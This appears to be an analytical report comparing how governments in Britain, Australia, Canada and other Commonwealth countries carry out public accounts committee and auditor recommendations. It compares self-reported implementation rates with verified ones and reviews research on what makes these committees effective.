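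Rupert Lowe, a member of the committee, asked what happens to accounting officers who fail, noting that a private-sector director who keeps missing filing deadlines can end up banned from running a company. Bowler replied that the Treasury leaves competent finance departments alone and lets them spend more without its approval, while it supervises weak ones much more closely. Lowe then asked how many people had been fired for failing to deliver accounts on time. Bowler could give no number, and said that quite a few permanent secretaries had moved recently, but probably not for that reason. The accounting officer's personal responsibility seems to consist mainly of having to explain failures in public, though the department may also face closer Treasury supervision.

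According to HM Treasury's page *Treasury minutes progress report*, the committee will also recall accounting officers if it is not satisfied with their department's performance after a hearing. Staddon describes how this worked under Margaret Hodge, who became chair in 2010. The committee held a recall session twice a year on whether departments had implemented its recommendations, and planned to choose some of the reports for these sessions at random. Hodge also called back civil servants to answer for what they had done in previous jobs. Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, objected to the committee's treatment of officials after it made one give evidence under oath.

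Personal responsibility weakens when officials move on, and summoning them to answer for their previous jobs addresses this. At the March 2026 hearing the chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked every witness when they had been appointed, a practice he had recently introduced. They answered 2022, 2022 and 2023. When another member asked Philip Duffy, chief executive of the Environment Agency, whether his predecessor had moved staff away from inspecting pollution, he replied that it was difficult to comment on events long before his time. That was a fair answer, but turnover also means that an official who agrees to a recommendation with a distant target date has a good chance of having left by then.

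### From hearing to progress report

The early stages move quickly. In October 2025 the National Audit Office reported on faulty energy-saving work that had led to damp and mould in some homes. According to HM Treasury, the committee took evidence from the energy department on 13 November and published its report on 23 January 2026. The Treasury then published the government's reply.

The National Audit Office writes the first draft of the committee's report, as Staddon notes, so the two bodies' recommendations often rest on the same evidence. The government has a formal duty to respond to the committee but not to the auditors. After a hearing, a department must therefore accept or refuse in writing advice that it could otherwise have quietly ignored.

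Departments usually accept the committee's recommendations. In 2012–13 they accepted 82% in whole or in part, compared with about 40% for other select committees. Staddon gives two reasons, neither of which has much to do with the committee's power. Departments have already agreed the facts in the audit report, so disputing them later is awkward, and the committee asks for better execution of a policy, which is easier to concede than a change of policy. Dunleavy and colleagues worried that auditors might "pull" their "punches" because they need to clear reports with departments. If so, the recommendations that reach the committee would already be somewhat easier to accept. Staddon thinks that private briefings from the auditors and the committee's own criticism reduce this risk.

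Until 2012 there was little systematic information on what departments did after accepting a recommendation. Elston and Zhang, in *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?* (2022), trace the change to a motion that Hodge moved in December 2010. The Commons called on the government to ensure that departments implemented every recommendation they had accepted, and that the relevant minister made a statement to the House about any still not implemented a year after acceptance.

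The Treasury responded with *Progress on implementing recommendations from the Committee of Public Accounts* (2012). The next edition, *Progress on implementing recommendations from 28 Committee of Public Accounts reports* (2012), followed six months later and also covered five National Audit Office reports. The series reached its 22nd edition in December 2025. The reports replaced the entries that departments had been expected to put in their own annual reports, which at least brought everything together. But a written entry is much less demanding for a minister than what the House had asked for in its 2010 motion, which would have required a defence minister to explain the empty homes to the Commons in person.

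### What Elston and Zhang found

Thomas Elston of Oxford University and Yuxi Zhang of the London School of Economics carried out the first large study of the progress reports. In *Implementing public accounts committee recommendations* (2022), they followed all 615 of the committee's recommendations from 2010 to 2012 through the first 14 reports, up to November 2020. The government had accepted 524 actions, and departments reported on them as follows.

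| Status by November 2020 | Accepted actions |
|---|---|
| Implemented | 93.7% |
| Department withdrew its acceptance | 2.7% |
| New report or policy replaced the action | 1.5% |
| Department gave no update | 1.5% |
| Still in progress | 1 action |

The one action still in progress concerned debt collection by the Department for Education.

The 93.7% is high, but it is the most flattering kind of implementation rate because departments reported it themselves and it covers only the actions they accepted. If each accepted action corresponds to one recommendation, departments accepted 85% of the 615 recommendations and reported carrying out 80%. GAO's latest rate, 77%, also counts every recommendation, but its staff verify the results and it takes the count sooner, while the British departments had at least eight years. The figures give no reason to believe that the committee gets more recommendations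 implemented than GAO does without one.

The final British rate was high mainly because departments kept closing old recommendations. Staddon cites a National Audit Office figure from 2013, when the government had implemented 58% of the recommendations from the same session. The auditors expected the figure to reach 90% eventually, and their forecast was about right.

Elston and Zhang also tried to measure whether departments met their own deadlines. Only 110 of the 524 accepted actions, or 21%, had both a target date and a completion date. Departments completed about a third of these within six months of the original target, early or late, and two-thirds within 12 months. This means that roughly 14% of all the accepted actions can be confirmed as finished within a year of the target. Many others may have been just as prompt, but departments that record exact dates are probably better organised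 than those that do not.

Some actions appeared punctual only because their target dates had been revised. When Elston and Zhang measured against the final target date instead of the original one, 11 more actions fell within the six-month window and no action was more than 24 months late. By this measure, the Ministry of Defence would be on time if it met its November 2026 date for the empty homes, despite having missed the first date by more than four years.

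Implementation also varied with the kind of action. Departments were fastest and most thorough when the committee asked them to change internal management, or to issue guidance and supervise public bodies at arm's length from ministers. They did less well at managing outside contractors and publishing information. They were slowest with analysis and research, partly because research takes time, and they tended to report it as complete before anyone knew the results. This pattern fits Paul's account of American agencies, which favour recommendations that suit their existing plans. A department can also issue guidance without anything changing for the people it serves.

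Two of the closed actions show what can count as "implemented". In November 2011 the committee asked the Department of Health to clarify the rules on personal budgets, which let people arrange their own social care, and to develop a complaints process. The department accepted the recommendation, revised its timetable three times and settled on April 2016. It then certified the action as complete, and the official record counted the recommendation as implemented, although the department had not introduced the new system it had promised for appealing decisions about care. It offered to do further work on appeals by April 2020.

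In the other case, which should have been easy, the committee asked the environment department early in 2012 to release the information it used to evaluate how local flood authorities managed risk. The department instead promised to complete such an evaluation, with a vague target about three years away. It closed the action early without doing the evaluation, and pointed to material that was already public.

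Elston and Zhang call these signs of possible gaming, meaning that departments misrepresent or exaggerate their compliance. They lacked the resources to compare what the committee asked for with what departments delivered across all 524 actions, so the study does not show what share of closures such cases make up. The examples do show that the reporting rules allowed them. But in the care case, officials may have believed that a partial reform was enough to close the entry.

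To make gaming harder, Elston and Zhang propose a fixed publication schedule, precise completion dates, and limits on departments' freedom to set and revise their deadlines. They also want the Treasury to define when an accounting officer may call an action implemented, and to make departments state which parts they have dropped. The last change would probably do the most good, because a department that had not created the appeal system would have had to say so beside the word "implemented". But departments would still be describing their own work, and an official willing to overstate progress could also leave omissions off the list.

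### What is open now

The December 2025 progress report covers committee reports from the 2017–19 parliamentary session onwards. Its contents page lists the sessions but not how many recommendations departments have completed, missed or given a new date, so an MP who wanted those totals would have to count the entries.

For the 2017–19 session, the Treasury lists 110 of the committee's reports as completed and two with recommendations outstanding. One of the 110 never had any recommendations, and the Treasury relies on the departments' own statements that the others are complete. The entries for 2017–19 fill 8 pages, those for 2022–23 fill 63 and those for 2023–24 fill 91, as one would expect if departments complete most recommendations within about five years and a few take longer.

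Besides the empty homes, the unresolved report from 2017–19 concerned Help to Buy, a scheme that lent people part of the price of a newly built home. The committee asked the housing department to evaluate what the scheme had achieved since 2017, and the government agreed. Ministers planned to end Help to Buy in March 2023, and the recommendation was still open in December 2025. An evaluation finished after a scheme ends may help with the next one, but it can't improve the value of the scheme it evaluates, which was the committee's concern.

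The next edition, HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes progress report* (2026), came out on 4 June 2026 and covers sessions as far back as 2010–12, the period that Elston and Zhang studied.

Departments also write to the committee between editions. In March 2025 the committee published a report on the use of AI in government, and the government replied in July and September, according to UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024). On 18 May 2026 Emran Mian, permanent secretary at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, updated the committee by letter on six of the recommendations. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which summarises and quotes the letter, gives these dates.

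| What the recommendation concerns | Original date | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the cost of outdated computer systems | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Tracking the money set aside to fix those systems | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Closing gaps in digital skills | March 2026 | Completed in May 2026 |
| Making it easier to buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Digital leadership in departments (two recommendations) | June 2026 | December 2026 |

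The department moved the date for five of the six and finished the other about two months late. On the cost of outdated systems, Mian said it had taken time to put enough staff and money in place. More generally, he cited changes to the organisations involved and the need to fit the work into wider government priorities. He said the department remained committed to carrying out the recommendations in full.

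Delays of six to nine months are short compared with the Ministry of Defence's, and the department reported some real progress, such as a purchasing system that gives public bodies access to 598 AI suppliers. But three of the dates had already passed, and a reader of the letter cannot tell whether the department would have finished sooner if it had faced consequences for missing them. Nor can a reader tell from a new date and a renewed commitment whether the work is nearly done or has barely started.

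The same department sent a more informative letter three days later. The committee had written in April to chase a recommendation from another inquiry, for a prioritised list of the government's outdated computer systems. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), the department replied that it could not produce a sound list because the data it had collected in 2024 were incomplete and out of date, and because a system's severity score was a poor guide to how much inefficiency it caused. It offered other approaches. Unlike a revised date, this answer gave the committee reasons that it could dispute or accept as evidence that its recommendation had been impractical.

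When the government lets a promise lapse, the committee's main option is to publish another report. On 9 September 2026 the committee called for an independent body to run all the schemes that compensate people harmed by public bodies. The government had said it would make a substantive statement on the matter by summer 2026. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), no statement had appeared, and 76% of people who answered its survey had found claiming distressing or retraumatising.

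### Thirty-seven years of qualified accounts

The clearest example of a recurring, unresolved finding is at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits. Its auditor has qualified its accounts every year for decades, meaning he signs them but records a serious reservation. At the March 2026 hearing, Rupert Lowe said this had happened for 37 consecutive years, and the officials did not dispute the figure. The reservation concerns fraud and error, because a large amount of the money Parliament votes for benefits goes to people who are not entitled to it or is paid in the wrong amounts.

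Lowe complained that the department had got used to having its accounts qualified. Qualified accounts would make a company's banks and suppliers nervous, and they might stop giving it credit, whereas a government department suffers nothing comparable. He thought that the department and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, whose accounts the auditor also qualifies for fraud and error, had a cultural problem that more training would not solve.

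Bowler answered that some fraud and error is "almost inherent" in the systems the two organisations run, and denied that anyone was complacent. He cited HMRC, which had put many more staff on compliance checks and had reduced its losses by more than £850 million compared with 2021, though the auditor still qualifies HMRC's accounts.

The department's case has merit. A department that has halved its losses still receives a qualification if the remaining sum is large, just as one that has done nothing does. GAO's refusal to give credit for partial action has the same drawback. Some of the overpayments are also outside the department's direct control, because they come from claimants' fraud or honest mistakes rather than officials' errors. A department can correct its own errors, but it can reduce fraud only by making more checks, which cost money and can delay payments to people who are entitled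 to them. Some fraud will presumably remain because stopping it would cost more than it takes.

The strength of this defence depends on how much each cause contributes, which Bowler did not say. If claimants' fraud accounts for most of the overpayments, a permanent qualification may be a poor guide to how well the department works, but 37 years of qualified accounts is very hard to excuse if much of the money is lost through officials' own mistakes. Either way, annual public findings by the auditor, all available to the committee, have not been enough to bring losses down to a level the auditor can accept.

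The Environment Agency's accounts, which the committee discussed at the same hearing, are a contrast. For 2022–23 the auditor qualified them on four grounds. Duffy said the agency cleared three of these in his first year. The hardest was the value of its flood defences, which consist of 255,700 assets, from pipes to the Thames Barrier. The agency took two years to agree a method with the auditors and another two to collect about 10 million items of data, much of which it had never held. It now uses the data to decide which embankments to repair first.

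The agency needed to know the condition of its embankments anyway, and Duffy could persuade his staff to measure them by explaining that the results would help them plan repairs. The agency could also solve the problem by itself, with enough money for computers and surveys, whereas the benefits department would need millions of claimants to report their circumstances correctly.

### What officials do before the hearing

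Staddon argues that counting recommendations probably understates the committee's influence. Officials know that auditors may examine a programme and that the accounting officer may then have to defend it in public. Some will therefore correct problems before an auditor finds them, and implementation rates don't include those corrections. If fear of the committee made every department behave well, the committee would have no recommendations to count.

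Most of the evidence for this comes from close observers of the committee. Staddon quotes Flegmann, who wrote in 1979 that the committee had a continuous influence on departments, and that departments made every effort to avoid having their permanent secretary called before it. Ten years later, Drewry wrote that it could make even the most senior permanent secretary "tremble". In their research on select committees, Russell and Benton list the ability to generate fear as one form of influence.

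These observers agree, and the mechanism is plausible, but their accounts describe how officials feel about hearings and do not show that this leads to better-run programmes. Officials can also reduce their chance of an embarrassing hearing by closing a recommendation early, as the environment department did with flood risk, or by agreeing to things they do not expect to do. Staddon acknowledges the criticism that public accounts committees can discourage innovation and risk-taking. Anticipating a hearing could also lead a civil servant to avoid a promising but uncertain project because it might fail.

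The deadlines for publishing accounts offer a rough test of whether fear of a committee hearing moves departments. The legal deadline is 31 January, and for the latest year every body met it except the College of Policing. The Treasury also wants accounts published months earlier, before Parliament's summer break. Before the pandemic 76% of public bodies met this target, but the share then fell to 42% and has recovered only to 64%. The same accounting officers sign the accounts and face the same committee in both cases, so if fear of a hearing were a strong force by itself, more of them would probably meet the summer target. The comparison is imperfect, because a later deadline is easier to meet and some bodies were waiting for pension data from local government, but embarrassment alone seems to move departments less than a legal deadline does.

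Duffy gave the committee more encouraging evidence from the agency's inspections of water companies. It had increased its water staff from 91 to nearly 500 and was carrying out 10,000 inspections of waste water sites that year, publishing the results on a website. A quarter of inspections in the first year found a breach, and he put the latest rate at about 3%. He said the agency could not take action over 2,500 breaches a year, but it could make them public. If the figures are comparable, checking and publicity brought a large improvement. But water companies also know that the agency can punish some of them, and nobody has reported how similar sites fared without inspections.

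To measure how much departments improve because they expect a hearing, researchers would need to compare them with similar departments that do not expect one. The committee's usual selection of cases does not allow this comparison, because it tends to call the departments with the worst problems. The plan to choose reports at random for recall sessions could have helped, because researchers could have compared the recommendations selected with those that were not. But the chance of selection would also have given every department some reason to keep its promises, and the comparison would have missed any improvement that resulted.

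## Australia and Canada: auditors who check whether recommendations were carried out

Elston and Zhang found signs that British departments exaggerate some of their progress, but they could not check every claim. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has checked such claims by its own government on a smaller scale. Every year it asks departments whether they have carried out its recommendations, and since 2019 it has also audited some of their answers. The audits give very different results from the departments' own answers.

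### Asking and auditing

Each year, ANAO surveys the bodies whose performance it has audited to ask whether they have implemented its recommendations. It made 161 recommendations in the financial year 2021–22 (July to June), and the bodies reported that they had implemented 80% of them within 24 months. In the previous four years, the figure was between 77% and 84%. The survey is cheap and covers nearly every recommendation, but it relies on the bodies to assess their own work.

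In an audit of implementation, auditors pick a set of recommendations that a body has agreed to, read its files and meet its staff. They then decide whether the body carried out each recommendation as intended, and usually class it as fully, largely or partly implemented, not implemented, or still under way.

In April 2020 the auditors recommended that the National Indigenous Australians Agency, which leads federal policy for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, publish certain procurement policies and employment results every year. The agency published them that August and recorded the recommendation as implemented. Four years later the auditors found that the agency had never updated them, and classed the recommendation as partly implemented. An official surveyed in late 2020 could honestly have reported it as implemented.

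### Seven audits

The series has covered 183 agreed recommendations from the Auditor-General and parliamentary committees. The percentages are calculated from the counts in ANAO's seventh audit.

| Published | Audited | Examined | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Four agriculture and infrastructure bodies | 23 | 6 (26%) |
| June 2020 | Four education and health bodies | 33 | 33 (100%) |
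| April 2021 | Department of Defence | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| May 2022 | Department of Home Affairs | 25 | 16 (64%) |
| May 2023 | Three bodies in the Attorney-General's portfolio | 27 | 7 (26%) |
| February 2024 | Department of Finance | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| November 2024 | Two Indigenous affairs bodies | 25 | 9 (36%) |

The bodies had fully implemented 94 of the 183 recommendations, or 51%. Without the 2020 audit, the share is 41%. That audit concluded that "nothing came to the ANAO's attention" to suggest that the bodies had failed to act. Auditors normally use that wording after more limited testing, so the audit's perfect score may be less reliable than the others. However, work was still under way on 22 of the 89 recommendations that had not been fully implemented, and some of those will presumably be finished.

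Recommendations that bodies had reported as implemented give a better measure of exaggeration than the 51%, which includes many cases where the body never claimed to have finished. The first six audits examined 72 such recommendations from the Auditor-General, and the seventh added 15. Of these 87, the auditors judged 49 (56%) fully implemented, 13 (15%) largely, 20 (23%) partly and 5 (6%) not implemented. Bodies had therefore overstated their progress on 38 of the 87, including 25 that were only partly implemented or not implemented.

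If the same proportions applied to the whole survey, bodies would report 80 of every 100 recommendations as implemented, but auditors would find 57 at least largely implemented and 45 fully. The verified rate would be 23 percentage points below the self-reported rate, or 35 points below if only full implementation counted.

This is a rough estimate, because the auditors choose a department or portfolio and then look at its recommendations, so the 87 are not a random sample. Overstatement also varied a great deal between bodies, so the average gap is a poor guide to how far to trust any particular department. The National Indigenous Australians Agency claimed to have implemented all 11 of its Auditor-General recommendations, but the auditors agreed on four. Indigenous Business Australia, a much smaller body that provides business support and investment, claimed to have implemented all four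 of its recommendations. The auditors agreed on three and classed the other as largely implemented.

### What bodies had closed

Some of the disagreements were about standards. The National Indigenous Australians Agency agreed to make its performance measures show outcomes and rewrote them, but the auditors thought only two of the 16 new measures were appropriate. An official could have believed in good faith that a new set of measures was what the auditors wanted.

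Other closures are harder to defend. In February 2022 the auditors recommended that the agency revise its plan for remote housing in the Northern Territory so that the public could see how each government would meet its commitments. In November the agency closed the recommendation as implemented, although its closure report stated that "it would not be practical" to amend the plan at that stage. The agency had refused the recommendation, perhaps reasonably.

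The same agency had promised to place an officer in the territory's housing department, partly to check that Aboriginal communities had a real say in decisions. It closed that recommendation in the same month, seven months before the officer started work.

### Owners, deadlines and evidence

ANAO attributes good implementation to routine administration. It advises bodies to assign responsibility for each recommendation, set a timeline, track progress, have an audit committee review that progress, and obtain assurance that the work is complete. Its audits found failures in all of these steps, though some seem to matter more than others.

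In a few cases, no specific official was responsible for carrying out a recommendation. The National Indigenous Australians Agency had not explicitly assigned responsibility for the ten parliamentary committee recommendations that the auditors examined. In June 2024 it told its audit committee that it was still assigning people to recommendations from a report published in 2021. But assigning responsibility was not enough to ensure implementation. The agency had assigned responsibility for all 11 Auditor-General recommendations and fully implemented four. The Department of Finance had named officers for 17 of its 18 and fully implemented eight, according to ANAO's *Implementation of Parliamentary Committee and Auditor-General Recommendations*, the sixth audit in the series.

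Far fewer recommendations had deadlines than had assigned owners. The Department of Finance, which oversees the rules on how the rest of the government manages public money, had set deadlines for four of its 18 recommendations, although its tracking system had a field for due dates. It had also closed four recommendations without adequate evidence. The National Indigenous Australians Agency set deadlines for seven of its 11 Auditor-General recommendations and met the original deadline once.

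Australian government bodies also have audit committees, which are supposed to give the head of the organisation independent advice on risks and controls. The committee at the National Indigenous Australians Agency noted the closure of all 11 recommendations, but the agency had not shown it the closure reports for ten of them.

At Indigenous Business Australia, the equivalent committee received updates for a year that mostly repeated the organisation's original response to the auditors. In September 2022 the committee asked for evidence. Staff then wrote closure reports for five of the six items they had marked as completed, found they could not show that the sixth was complete, and reopened it. They finished it by July 2024, without anyone outside the organisation having to intervene.

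These explanations are plausible, but the audits do not test them. The four education and health bodies that implemented everything also had weaknesses in how they managed committee recommendations. Some recommendations are harder than others, and departments may be less likely to set dates for the hard ones. Auditors can also see missing plans and dates in the files more easily than they can see an official's reluctance.

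The seventh audit cost about A$450,000, or A$18,000 for each recommendation examined. At that rate, checking all 161 recommendations from 2021–22 would cost about A$2.9 million. That would pay for about five ordinary performance audits at the average cost of A$571,000 in *Snapshot*, ANAO's review of 44 performance audits in 2024–25. This explains why ANAO checks only a sample. It does not run these audits every year, and it lists the next one only as a potential topic for 2026–27.

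Auditors can also re-examine the original problem. In 2022 ANAO found that the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on technology, had bought technology services badly in all nine cases ANAO examined. Pollock (2025), in *DTA "partly effective" in ICT procurement reforms*, reports that when the auditors returned three years later, the expected improvements had not taken hold and the agency's purchasing still did not fully comply with the rules. Such an audit comes closer to showing whether the problem went away, which is presumably what the public cares about.

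### Canada's follow-ups

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) gives an implementation rate of 88% for 2024–25, up from 84% the year before, for recommendations from performance audits and from examinations of government-owned corporations. The target is 85% three years after a report reaches Parliament. The audited organisations regularly supply data on their progress, and the Office repeats its original measurements when it can.

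In October 2025 Canada's Auditor General published a full follow-up audit of whether Indigenous Services Canada had acted on six audits issued between 2015 and 2022, on subjects such as drinking water and health care. According to Academica's *Auditor General releases report on ISC progress on previous audits*, the department had failed to implement 53% of the recommendations, although its spending had grown by 84% between 2019–20 and 2023–24.

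The 88% rate covers the whole government, while the 47% rate covers a single department with long-standing problems, so the difference between them is not equivalent to the Australian gap. The auditors may well have returned to that department because they expected poor results. Still, a department can leave most of its recommendations undone, some of them for up to ten years, even when the national rate is high. The office plans to publish its first annual report on the status of past recommendations in 2026–27 and to start work on a public website for tracking them.

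Provincial rates are lower. The Auditor General of Manitoba (2022) followed up 41 recommendations from 2017 and 2018 in their third year. Audited bodies had implemented or resolved 21 (51%), 13 were in progress, three were no longer relevant, and four would not be implemented. The later figures in the office's *Follow-up of Previously Issued Recommendations* come from the audited bodies' management. By September 2025, these bodies had implemented 25 of 57 newer recommendations (44%). Of the 297 recommendations that the office issued between 2018 and 2021 and has finished following, 39% were implemented or resolved after four years. Public bodies in British Columbia had implemented 66% of 151 recommendations, according to the Office of the Auditor General of British Columbia's *Government implemented two-thirds of recommendations to improve programs and services* (2025).

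| Follow-up | Recommendations | When | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAO survey | 161 from 2021–22 | Within 2 years | 80% |
| ANAO audits | 183 agreed ones | Varied | 51% |
| Office of the Auditor General of Canada | Federal audits | 3 years | 88% |
| Office of the Auditor General of British Columbia | 151 from 2019–2023 | About 2 to 6 years | 66% |
| Auditor General of Manitoba | 41 from 2017–2018 | Third year | 51% |
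| Auditor General of Manitoba | 297 from 2018–2021 | 4 years | 39% |

Canada's federal rate in this table is more than twice Manitoba's, probably not only because federal officials are more diligent. Managers in Manitoba may be more candid, or their auditors may ask for changes that are harder to make. Manitoba's 39% and the Australian survey's 80% both depend at least partly on what managers reported, so self-reported rates can differ from each other by even more than they differ from verified ones.

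Some of the differences could come from how offices treat partial work. In Queensland, where audited bodies assess themselves, the Queensland Parliament reports that 43% of recommendations were fully implemented and 52% partially implemented. An office that counted both could report 95%. Offices also treat refused recommendations differently. ANAO's audits exclude them, while GAO counts them as failures in its 77%. The Australian rate is lower even though this difference should favour it, but GAO waits several years before it counts and covers every agency. The seventh Australian audit covered recommendations between 20 months and four and a half years old, in two bodies that the auditors had chosen.

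Some of the variation may come from the auditors' own work. The Auditor-General of South Australia found in its first review that agencies had completed 28 of 64 recommendations, and concluded that the office could make its recommendations clearer and more feasible. The Australian comparison of claims with audit results avoids most of these problems because the audited body and the auditor judge the same recommendation. It is the only comparison here that gives a usable estimate of how much bodies overstate implementation.

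### What committees do with the checks

Australia's federal public accounts committee is the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, whose members come from both houses of Parliament. It gives the Auditor-General a list of the subjects Parliament considers most important, and 11 of the 44 performance audits in 2024–25 were on that list. That year the committee completed four inquiries that drew on 24 audits.

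By considering several audits together, the committee can ask for changes to rules that apply to every department. It held one inquiry into five audits of how public bodies buy goods and services. ANAO reports that when the government revised its procurement rules in July 2024, 22% of the changes came directly from audits and another 9% from that inquiry. These percentages don't reflect how important each change was, but here the committee seems to have added something to the auditors' work. The committee has also used the auditors' checks to challenge departments' claims about themselves. Its chair said in a JCPAA statement that the Auditor-General had found "a persistent optimism bias" in how agencies report their own cyber security.

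In the three audits that allow a comparison within the same body, recommendations from parliamentary committees were implemented no more often than the auditors' own. According to ANAO, Defence had fully or largely implemented 10 of 18 committee recommendations and 11 of 14 from the Auditor-General. The figures were 3 of 6 and 6 of 12 for Finance, and 2 of 10 and 5 of 11 for the National Indigenous Australians Agency. Overall, the shares were 44% for committees and 59% for the Auditor-General. Many of the committee recommendations came from policy inquiries, on subjects such as food prices in remote communities, and were probably more demanding. At Finance, where five of the six committee recommendations came from the public accounts committee, the two shares were equal.

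These figures cover only recommendations that the government agreed to, and it often does not reply at all. The Senate expects a reply to a committee report within three months and the House of Representatives within six. Of the replies that arrived in the two years to mid-2024, 6% met the Senate's deadline and 23% met the House's. In June 2023, every reply then due on a public accounts committee report was late.

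In March 2024 an assistant minister proposed clearing the backlog of more than 340 unanswered reports with a standard response that the government "noted" each recommendation and that too much time had passed for a proper answer. By the end of August the government had given this response to 188 reports containing 2,464 recommendations, more than 13 times the number of recommendations ANAO has examined in all seven audits. About half of the reports dated from the previous parliament, which ended in 2022. These recommendations will not lower any implementation rate, because the government never agreed to them.

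Manitoba's public accounts committee now asks audited bodies for action plans and progress reports. An action plan has to state what the body will do and can include a date for each step, the details that the Australian auditors most often found missing. The National Indigenous Australians Agency had written plans for only five of the 21 recommendations the auditors examined. But the bodies still report on their own progress, and Manitoba's overall rates have not yet risen visibly, though most of the recommendations in the four-year figure predate the new process.

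At the federal level, a specialist committee, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs, took up the audit of Indigenous Services Canada. It published its own report, *2025 reports of the Auditor General of Canada* (2026), four months after the auditors'. By then the minister had promised to set out a plan of action in the spring of 2026.

Tasmania's committee has less leverage because no law or parliamentary rule obliges the government to answer it. It has also historically made less use of auditors. *An Analysis of the Sources of Public Accounts Committee Inquiries* (Jacobs, Jones and Smith, 2010) found that none of the Tasmanian committee's eight reports between 2001 and 2005 followed up the Auditor-General's work, compared with 13 of the federal committee's 22. The Tasmanian committee has since reviewed several audits, on subjects such as ambulance services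 and hospital rosters. It is now trying out a public list of its recommendations since 2015, the Parliament of Tasmania's *Recommendation Tracker*, which has columns for whether the government accepted each one, what the minister said and how far the work has got.

Nearly all of the entries for 2022 to 2025 are marked "TBC" (to be confirmed), including a 2022 request that the health department reply to the committee in writing. The only recommendation from those years marked complete is for the committee to revise its own terms of reference for a stadium inquiry.

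## Public accounts committees across the Commonwealth: powers, backlogs and follow-up

Public accounts committees in Britain, Australia and Canada are supported by large, well-funded audit offices, but governments still answer them late or carry out only part of what they promised. Most other countries in the Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries that are mostly former British territories, have a similar committee, often with far less support. Since 2002, researchers have sent these committees questionnaires to find out why some work better than others.

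### What the surveys found

Most of this research starts from *The Overseers* (2002) by David McGee, a New Zealand parliamentary official. *Organization, mandate, performance* (Pelizzo, 2013) reports that McGee covered 70 countries and argued that very small committees tend to work badly, that large ones need enough staff, and that every committee needs an opposition chair and a fair number of opposition members. In a small legislature, so many governing-party members are ministers that few remain to sit on the committee. McGee judged success by how far a committee keeps the government accountable for its spending, which is the right test but hard to measure.

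Also in 2002, the World Bank Institute, then the World Bank's training arm, surveyed committees in Asia, Australasia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Stapenhurst, Sahgal and colleagues (2005) analysed the answers in *Scrutinizing public expenditures* and reported a sample of 51 national, state and provincial parliaments. Later papers describe the same survey as covering 52 legislatures, 51 countries or 54 countries. The distinction between parliaments and countries matters because the sample counts Canadian provinces and Australian states as separate parliaments, although they share most of their political habits. The survey did not include Africa.

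Stapenhurst and colleagues relied partly on chairs' accounts of what their committees had achieved. The chairs claimed most success in improving how governments carried out policies and in getting information to parliament, and less in changing laws or bringing about prosecutions. The successful committees tended to concentrate on spending rather than policy. They could also investigate any past or present expense, check what the government had done about their recommendations, and rely on a close relationship with the auditor general.

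Pelizzo, Stapenhurst and colleagues (2006), in *What Makes Public Accounts Committees Work?*, used the same survey and concluded that formal powers help only under certain conditions, and that success also depended on members' behaviour, independent sources of information and media interest. A committee may have the right to follow up its recommendations without ever using it.

In 2009 the World Bank Institute and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association ran a larger survey of 58 legislatures, including 14 in Canada and four in Africa.

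| Work | Sample | Measure of success | What went with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee (2002) | 70 countries | Government kept accountable for spending | Adequate size and staff, opposition chair and members |
| Stapenhurst and colleagues (2005) | 51 parliaments | Results reported by chairs | Focus on spending, power to investigate and follow up, good relations with the auditor |
| Pelizzo and colleagues (2006) | Same survey | Scrutiny of government accounts | Members' behaviour, independent information, media interest |
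| Pelizzo (2011) | Same survey | Policy results, meetings and reports | Opposition members and staff, but not an opposition chair |
| Stapenhurst, Pelizzo and Jacobs (2013) | 58 legislatures | Effectiveness in the 2009 survey | Organisation, but not breadth of mandate |

In 2005 Stapenhurst and his co-authors counted particular powers among the main reasons for committees' success, but by 2013 he and others had found that the breadth of a committee's mandate made no difference. Both findings could be true, since one useful power may matter more than several minor ones, but they give governments little guidance on which powers to grant.

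Wehner (2003), in *Principles and patterns of financial scrutiny*, compared committees across the Commonwealth through an overview and specific examples, without scoring their success. In Jacobs and colleagues' summary of the argument, a committee's usefulness also depends on its resources and political environment, which its rules cannot guarantee.

### Why the evidence is weak

Chairs have an incentive to describe their own committees favourably, and their answers can also be wrong on simple facts. In the 2009 survey, Nepal reported both that its committee had no opposition members and that an opposition member chaired it.

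Researchers can avoid relying on opinions by counting meetings, hearings and reports, but activity is a poor measure of results. *Public Accounts Committees in the Pacific Region* (Pelizzo, 2013) tabulates the powers of eight Pacific committees and scores them out of 18. Based on the answers they gave, Fiji and Vanuatu both score 12, though Vanuatu left four questions blank. Yet Fiji's committee reported an average of nearly 83 meetings a year, while Vanuatu's averaged one every three years.

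Fiji's committee was the busiest in the region and reported meeting daily in 2007–08. However, it was not a committee of an elected parliament, because the armed forces had overthrown the government in December 2006 and Fiji had no elected parliament again until 2014.

The same problem appears in Africa. *Public Accounts Committees in Eastern and Southern Africa* (Pelizzo and Kinyondo, 2014) reports a survey of committee chairs and clerks from 11 parliaments, who were asked 87 questions at a conference in Kampala in May 2013. Their committees met on 66 to 78 days a year on average, while a typical committee elsewhere held 46 meetings in three years. They were also larger than average, with slightly more staff, and opposition members chaired 80% of them. By McGee's criteria they should have outperformed committees in the rest of the world. But Pelizzo and Kinyondo cite analysts who regard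 eight of the 11 as ineffective, and suspect that some members attend for the allowances.

*Legislative Oversight in Public Financial Management* (Mills and de Lay, 2016), a review published by the UK's aid department, looked for studies since 2005 on audit offices, legislative committees and citizens' audits in low- and middle-income countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. It found 35 and discarded 11 as low quality. The discarded studies tended to score badly on several criteria, although Mills and de Lay noted that a low rating could simply mean that a study had not fully explained its methods. Of the 24 they kept, four were specifically about public accounts committees.

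All four studies compared countries statistically, and none tested a reform. A link between strong committees and good government could therefore run in either direction, because a well-governed country may be more likely to set up a good committee. Pelizzo appears to have written all four papers, alone or with others, and three of them use the 2002 survey, so their agreement is much weaker support than agreement between four independent studies would be.

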